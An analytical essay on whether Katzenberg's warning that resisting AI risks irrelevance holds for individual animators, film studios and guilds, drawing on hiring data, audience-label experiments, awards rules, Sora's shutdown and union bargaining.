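Katzenberg's slogan, "To resist technology is to risk irrelevance", doesn't distinguish between an animator, a film studio and a guild. The warning is fairly sound for an ordinary artist who refuses AI alone, because a studio can hire somebody else. It is much weaker for studios and famous directors, several of whom have avoided generative AI and still drawn large audiences. It is weakest for a guild, because artists who refuse together can make it expensive for employers to proceed without them, at least while employers still need their work.

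### Few film-makers avoid AI completely

Editing and effects programs have included AI for years. According to the Kennedy group's paper, which Rushfield published in full, most productions use features such as noise removal without calling them AI. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) makes the same point. So a director who claims to work without AI usually means without generative AI, and sometimes means only that the finished images contain none.

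Generative AI is spreading too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026) reported in July that Hollywood companies were partnering with AI start-ups and using the technology more and more openly. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What We're Reading* (2026) reprints part of a September article from The Verge, which names Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Lionsgate among the studios that have started using AI.

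These reports support Katzenberg's claim that AI is not going away. They provide little evidence of what a studio loses by refusing it, because they count a company as a user whether it uses AI to tidy up a few backgrounds or to generate every frame.

### The artist who refuses alone

Suppose a studio wants 40 animators to use an AI tool, and one of them refuses. The other 39 go on using it, and the studio can replace her within weeks. She may lose her job, and her refusal changes almost nothing at the studio.

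Some artists can't refuse to use AI. Disney's contract with its animators, for example, lets the company require it. A freelancer can turn a job down, but the client can offer it to someone else. In the stock-image market described earlier, artists who didn't use AI tended to leave.

Employers also say they want people who can use AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 66% of business leaders said they wouldn't hire someone without AI skills. The labour-market data company Lightcast reported in 2025 that job adverts listing AI skills offered salaries 28% higher than adverts that didn't. Neither figure is specific to film. Managers may also be less strict when hiring than they say they are. Employers ask for AI skills more often in well-paid occupations, so a course in prompting wouldn't necessarily raise an animator's pay by 28%.

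Film-makers who use AI may gain an advantage first in pitching. *Deepfakes, AI Shorts and YouTube OGs* (Cobb, Patton and Seitz, 2026) reports that film-makers already use AI in their pitches to Hollywood executives. A director with a script and a few sketches may now be competing with someone who has an AI-made trailer.

Some experienced artists have found work by adopting AI. Connie He worked on Pixar's *Inside Out 2* before moving to Google DeepMind, and she thinks generative AI will allow more variety in animation, according to *Why a former Pixar artist sees AI as the future of animation* (Foley, 2026). About 45 people, including veterans of Pixar and DreamWorks, made her six-minute short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. That is a large crew for such a short film, but it included DeepMind researchers, and a company developing a new technology may accept a much larger crew than a studio trying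 to save money.

The best-known artists who refuse to use AI are doing well. Guillermo del Toro told NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI, and his *Frankenstein* later received nine Oscar nominations. Vince Gilligan, the creator of *Breaking Bad*, ended his series *Pluribus* with the credit "This show was made by humans", and Apple said it became the most watched programme on its streaming service. But they are poor examples for most artists. Companies pay for a del Toro film because they want del Toro. A lighting artist who refuses AI has much less protection, because few viewers could name the person who lit a film.

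To test Katzenberg's warning, researchers would have to follow animators with similar experience for several years and compare how much paid work went to those who used AI and those who refused it. Comparing the two groups without accounting for other differences could mislead in either direction. Cobb and colleagues report that some creators have taken up AI because they feel insecure about their jobs, which would make AI users look less successful. Studios may also give new tools to their best artists first, which would have the opposite effect. Katzenberg would be wrong about artists who refuse AI if they got as much work as similar artists who used it. If they lost work even on jobs that didn't involve AI, he would be more right than the evidence so far suggests.

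### Studios that go without

The producer Cary Woods makes a good case for experimenting with AI. He points to Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, which uses AI-generated video alongside archive material, and to Harmony Korine's *Aggro Dr1ft*, which combines thermal imaging with visual effects and AI. Korine called AI "just another layer". Woods wants rules on permission and payment, but warns the industry not to confuse protecting artists with preventing experiments.

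Woods's examples are good reasons to let directors try AI, but they don't show that a director who declines will fail, and Woods doesn't claim that they do. Soderbergh could use AI for the parts of a documentary that have no footage and not use it in his next thriller.

Other productions have publicly refused AI. The horror film *Heretic* (2024) ended with a notice that its makers had used no generative AI. It cost less than $10 million and took almost $60 million worldwide. DreamWorks used the credits of *The Bad Guys 2* (2025) to prohibit anyone from training AI on the film, which took about $240 million, but didn't promise there to avoid using AI itself. James Cameron kept generative AI out of *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025), which took more than $1 billion. He also sits on the board of the AI company Stability AI, so he evidently doesn't think that refusing AI on one film means resisting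 the technology.

These successes show that a film could do well without generative AI in 2024 and 2025. But AI could do little for a large production then, so refusing it put studios at little disadvantage. If rivals can make a comparable film for half the cost in 2030, a studio that still refuses will need to draw bigger audiences or make less ambitious films. The pressure to cut costs is already strong. Foley (2026) reports in *Toy Story 5 made $1 billion* that Pixar was laying off artists despite the film's success, and that the studio's future films will need lower budgets. A studio in that position will find it hard to turn down a cheaper method, even if its artists strongly dislike it.

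A studio can also wait and, if the tools improve, buy them later from whichever company survives, as Disney bought Pixar after missing the start of computer animation. Its staff will have less practice with them than competitors' staff, and the best AI artists may already work elsewhere. But a studio with famous characters and money in the bank can start several years late and remain relevant.

The warning would prove right for studios if those that refused generative AI consistently earned less, relative to what they spent, than similar studios that used it. Film profits vary enormously, so researchers would need to compare several years of releases with similar budgets and audiences. So far, big studios have released hardly any AI-made films to compare.

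### Do audiences care whether AI made it?

A studio that refuses AI might recover some of the extra cost if audiences preferred human work. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) condemned the AI performer Tilly Norwood, it said audiences "aren't interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience." The union gave no figures, and experiments support only the milder claim that people tend to like the same work somewhat less when they believe AI made it.

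Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people. They showed people the same texts but told them different things about who wrote them. People who thought AI was involved rated the texts about 6% lower on average, and the researchers found no reliable way to eliminate the penalty.

In a 2025 study, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton asked 556 people to choose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped ones. Readers were 13.7 percentage points more likely to prefer a passage when its label credited a human. The swapped labels had a similar influence, so many readers were responding to the label as well as to the writing.

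Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had a chatbot write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed the first half to more than 650 people. Half of the readers knew that AI had written it, while the rest believed it was Brown's. Those who knew rated the story as less authentic and more predictable, but they were willing to spend as much money and time as the others to read the ending. Afterwards, almost 40% of the participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

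All three studies used writing, most of it short. Viewers might mind AI more when a face on the screen isn't a real actor's, or they might stop thinking about it once the plot gets going. If the 6% penalty applied to film, a 50% saving on production would easily outweigh it for many studios.

Polls suggest that most people want to know when something was made by AI, though they may still choose to watch or listen to it. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 Americans in June 2025, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer that autumn and found that 80% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, although 97% had failed to pick out such music in a listening test.

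Advertisers have had mixed results with AI. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advert in December 2025 after a few days of mockery. Coca-Cola's AI Christmas advert drew similar complaints in 2024, but the company made another in 2025. System1, a company that tests adverts on ordinary viewers, gave both Coca-Cola adverts close to its highest score. The people who complain online may be a small part of the audience, or Coca-Cola's lorries and music may be so popular that viewers would like almost any advert that used them.

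Viewers are less forgiving when AI does a bad job. Amazon removed AI-generated English dubbing from several anime titles in December 2025 after viewers ridiculed the voices. The same month, it withdrew an AI-made video recap of its series *Fallout* that got the plot wrong. Viewers would probably have complained about those mistakes even if people had made them.

Box-office figures can't yet show how much a label affects ticket sales. The notice in *Heretic* appeared at the end, after the audience had already bought tickets. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which its backers have promoted as an AI film, will be more informative when it goes into wide release in January 2027. Even then, some people may see it out of curiosity, which would help the first such film much more than later ones.

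### What the awards allow

Awards rules give film-makers a reason to keep people in certain jobs, but they don't reward a film for avoiding AI. The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) cover films released in 2026. A role can compete for an acting Oscar only if it is credited in the film and was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored", and the Academy may ask how a film used generative AI. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) pointed out that the acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character.

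In other respects, the Academy says AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, The A.V. Club reports. A director who generates a crowd with AI therefore competes on equal terms with one who hires 300 extras, unless voters object to the use of AI.

The Golden Globes require everyone who enters a film to describe any generative AI used in making it, including changes to a performer's face or voice. CFJC Today's *Golden Globes Establishes New AI Guidelines For 2026 Awards Season* (2026) adds that a performance must come primarily from the credited performer, and that copying someone's likeness without permission disqualifies the entry.

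For animators, the definition of animation matters most. The Golden Globes (2026) rules require animators to create or significantly shape the characters' movements and performances with frame-by-frame techniques. Motion capture, which records an actor's movements, doesn't qualify unless animators substantially rework it. A film in which a video model generates the performances from prompts would probably fail, while one with AI backgrounds and hand-animated characters could pass. The Academy applied a similar idea when it ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature award.

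So a studio that replaces its animators altogether gives up its chance at these prizes. This matters to a company like Pixar, but not to the producers of most low-budget family films, who don't expect to win one.

### Sora and the risk of adopting early

Companies that embrace a technology can also choose badly. When OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024, the filmmaker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million expansion of his studio, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*. OpenAI released Sora to the public that December and followed it with Sora 2 and an app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

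Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app peaked at about 3.3 million in November, iAfrica reported. New downloads fell 32% in December, a month when most apps do well, according to figures quoted by Engadget. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) put the fall at 45% by January. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, six months after the app's launch, that it would close the app. Quartz reported that the professional service film-makers used would close too.

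OpenAI had other reasons to leave video generation besides falling downloads. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing power to another model and was unwilling to pay for training a new video model. By then, Sora 2 Pro also ranked only 19th in a comparison of video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

The ranking shows that Sora's failure wasn't a failure of AI video as a whole. A studio that had built its work around Sora could have moved to a better model, but it would have had to test the new model, rewrite its prompts and match the look of finished shots. The producers of *Critterz* had to find a new partner in the middle of production. Disney was less affected. Axios reported that no money had changed hands, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) explains that OpenAI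 was to pay for the characters entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares.

Perry's decision is harder to judge. The product that impressed him is gone, but American film production shrank sharply in the same period, which eliminated much of the demand for studio space. He may have avoided an expensive mistake, even if his reason was wrong.

Switching to a rival can bring legal trouble too. When ByteDance released its Seedance 2.0 model in February 2026, people used it to make videos of *The Lord of the Rings* and of stars such as Tom Cruise. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* quotes the union as standing "with the studios" against the model. A studio that had adopted Seedance would have been using a tool the rest of the industry was condemning.

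### Ed Catmull and Higgsfield

Artists can also deter people from adopting AI by thinking less of those who do. In August 2026 Ed Catmull, who co-founded Pixar and later ran both Pixar and Disney's animation studio, joined the jury of a $1 million AI film competition. Higgsfield, the company behind *Hell Grind*, was organising it to promote its software. *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition* (Lang, 2026) reports that entrants had to subscribe to Higgsfield and make their films in its program. The company advertised Catmull as "the man who invented 3D graphics".

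Foley (2026), in *Pixar co-founder's new AI role is reigniting animation's biggest debate*, asks whether Catmull's appointment was a "huge knife in the back" for animation. Catmull gave Higgsfield a direct link between Pixar's early films and AI video, which Katzenberg also uses in his letter. Lang doubted whether outsiders would accept the link, or whether artists would benefit from AI as much as they had from computer animation.

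Artists had an older reason to be wary of both men. In 2017 Disney, Pixar and Lucasfilm agreed to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit that accused them of agreeing with other studios not to recruit one another's animators, which would have held down wages. DreamWorks Animation, which Katzenberg ran at the time of the alleged agreements, settled for $50 million. The companies didn't admit wrongdoing, but animators who remember the case may distrust career advice from either executive.

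In Hollywood in 2026, people could damage their standing by embracing AI as well as by refusing it. Catmull, who retired from Disney in 2018, risks little by annoying animators, but a working director might lose collaborators. Many people who attended the Kennedy group's private meetings didn't want Rushfield to name them, even though the group aimed to keep artists in control of AI.

### When artists refuse together

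If all 40 animators in the earlier example refuse, the studio can't replace them within weeks. It has to delay the film, send the work abroad, rely on the software or make an offer. If each month of delay costs $3 million and assembling another crew would take four months, the studio should accept any demand that costs less than $12 million. If better AI cuts the delay to one month, the same artists can get no more than $3 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a joint refusal can work when one artist's refusal fails, and why it may stop working as AI improves.

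Each animator still has a reason to break ranks, because she would keep her wages and also benefit from any deal the others won. Unions reduce that temptation with strike votes, strike funds and penalties for members who cross a picket line. But American union contracts normally forbid strikes during their term, so the writers, actors and directors have largely given up the right to strike until 2030.

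US competition law protects employees who bargain together, but freelance illustrators are independent contractors, and if they agree to boycott a client, the law may treat them as competitors fixing prices. A freelance illustrator may therefore have to act alone in refusing AI, even if thousands of others agree with her.

The unions aren't asking their members to reject AI altogether. Jillian Arnold, who works on technology for IATSE, the union of film crews, said in October that its members "aren't opposed to new tools" but refuse to let technology erase their craft. UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script* reports that IATSE also wants members trained in AI. SAG-AFTRA's leaders attacked Sora 2, but TheWrap notes that they praised its system that lets people choose whether others can use their likeness. In March the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland,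 called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). This is close to what Katzenberg recommends.

In September 2026, when AI researchers were warning that the technology might destroy humanity, The Verge asked studios and unions for their reaction. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East replied, but none of the studios did. The Verge reported that entertainment unions were urging the public to stay focused on what AI was already doing. It concluded that the unions' campaign hadn't stopped the industry from embracing AI, but had given workers a way to fight back when AI harmed them. By that account, resisting AI made the unions more relevant.

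CWA, a union that represents media and communications workers, has asked Congress for a legal right to bargain collectively over AI at work, and both Writers Guilds signed its letter. American employers already have to bargain over wages and working conditions, but they can argue that adopting a new technology is a decision for management alone.

The Animation Guild's talks in 2027 could show whether Katzenberg's warning holds for a whole profession. If its members refused to work without better AI terms and the studios agreed to them, the warning would be wrong for a profession in a weak bargaining position as well as for writers and actors. If the studios finished their films without the guild and didn't rehire its members, the warning would be right. The result would be harder to interpret if the studios moved the work to artists abroad who didn't use AI, because cheaper labour would have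 replaced the animators, and accepting AI might not have saved their jobs.
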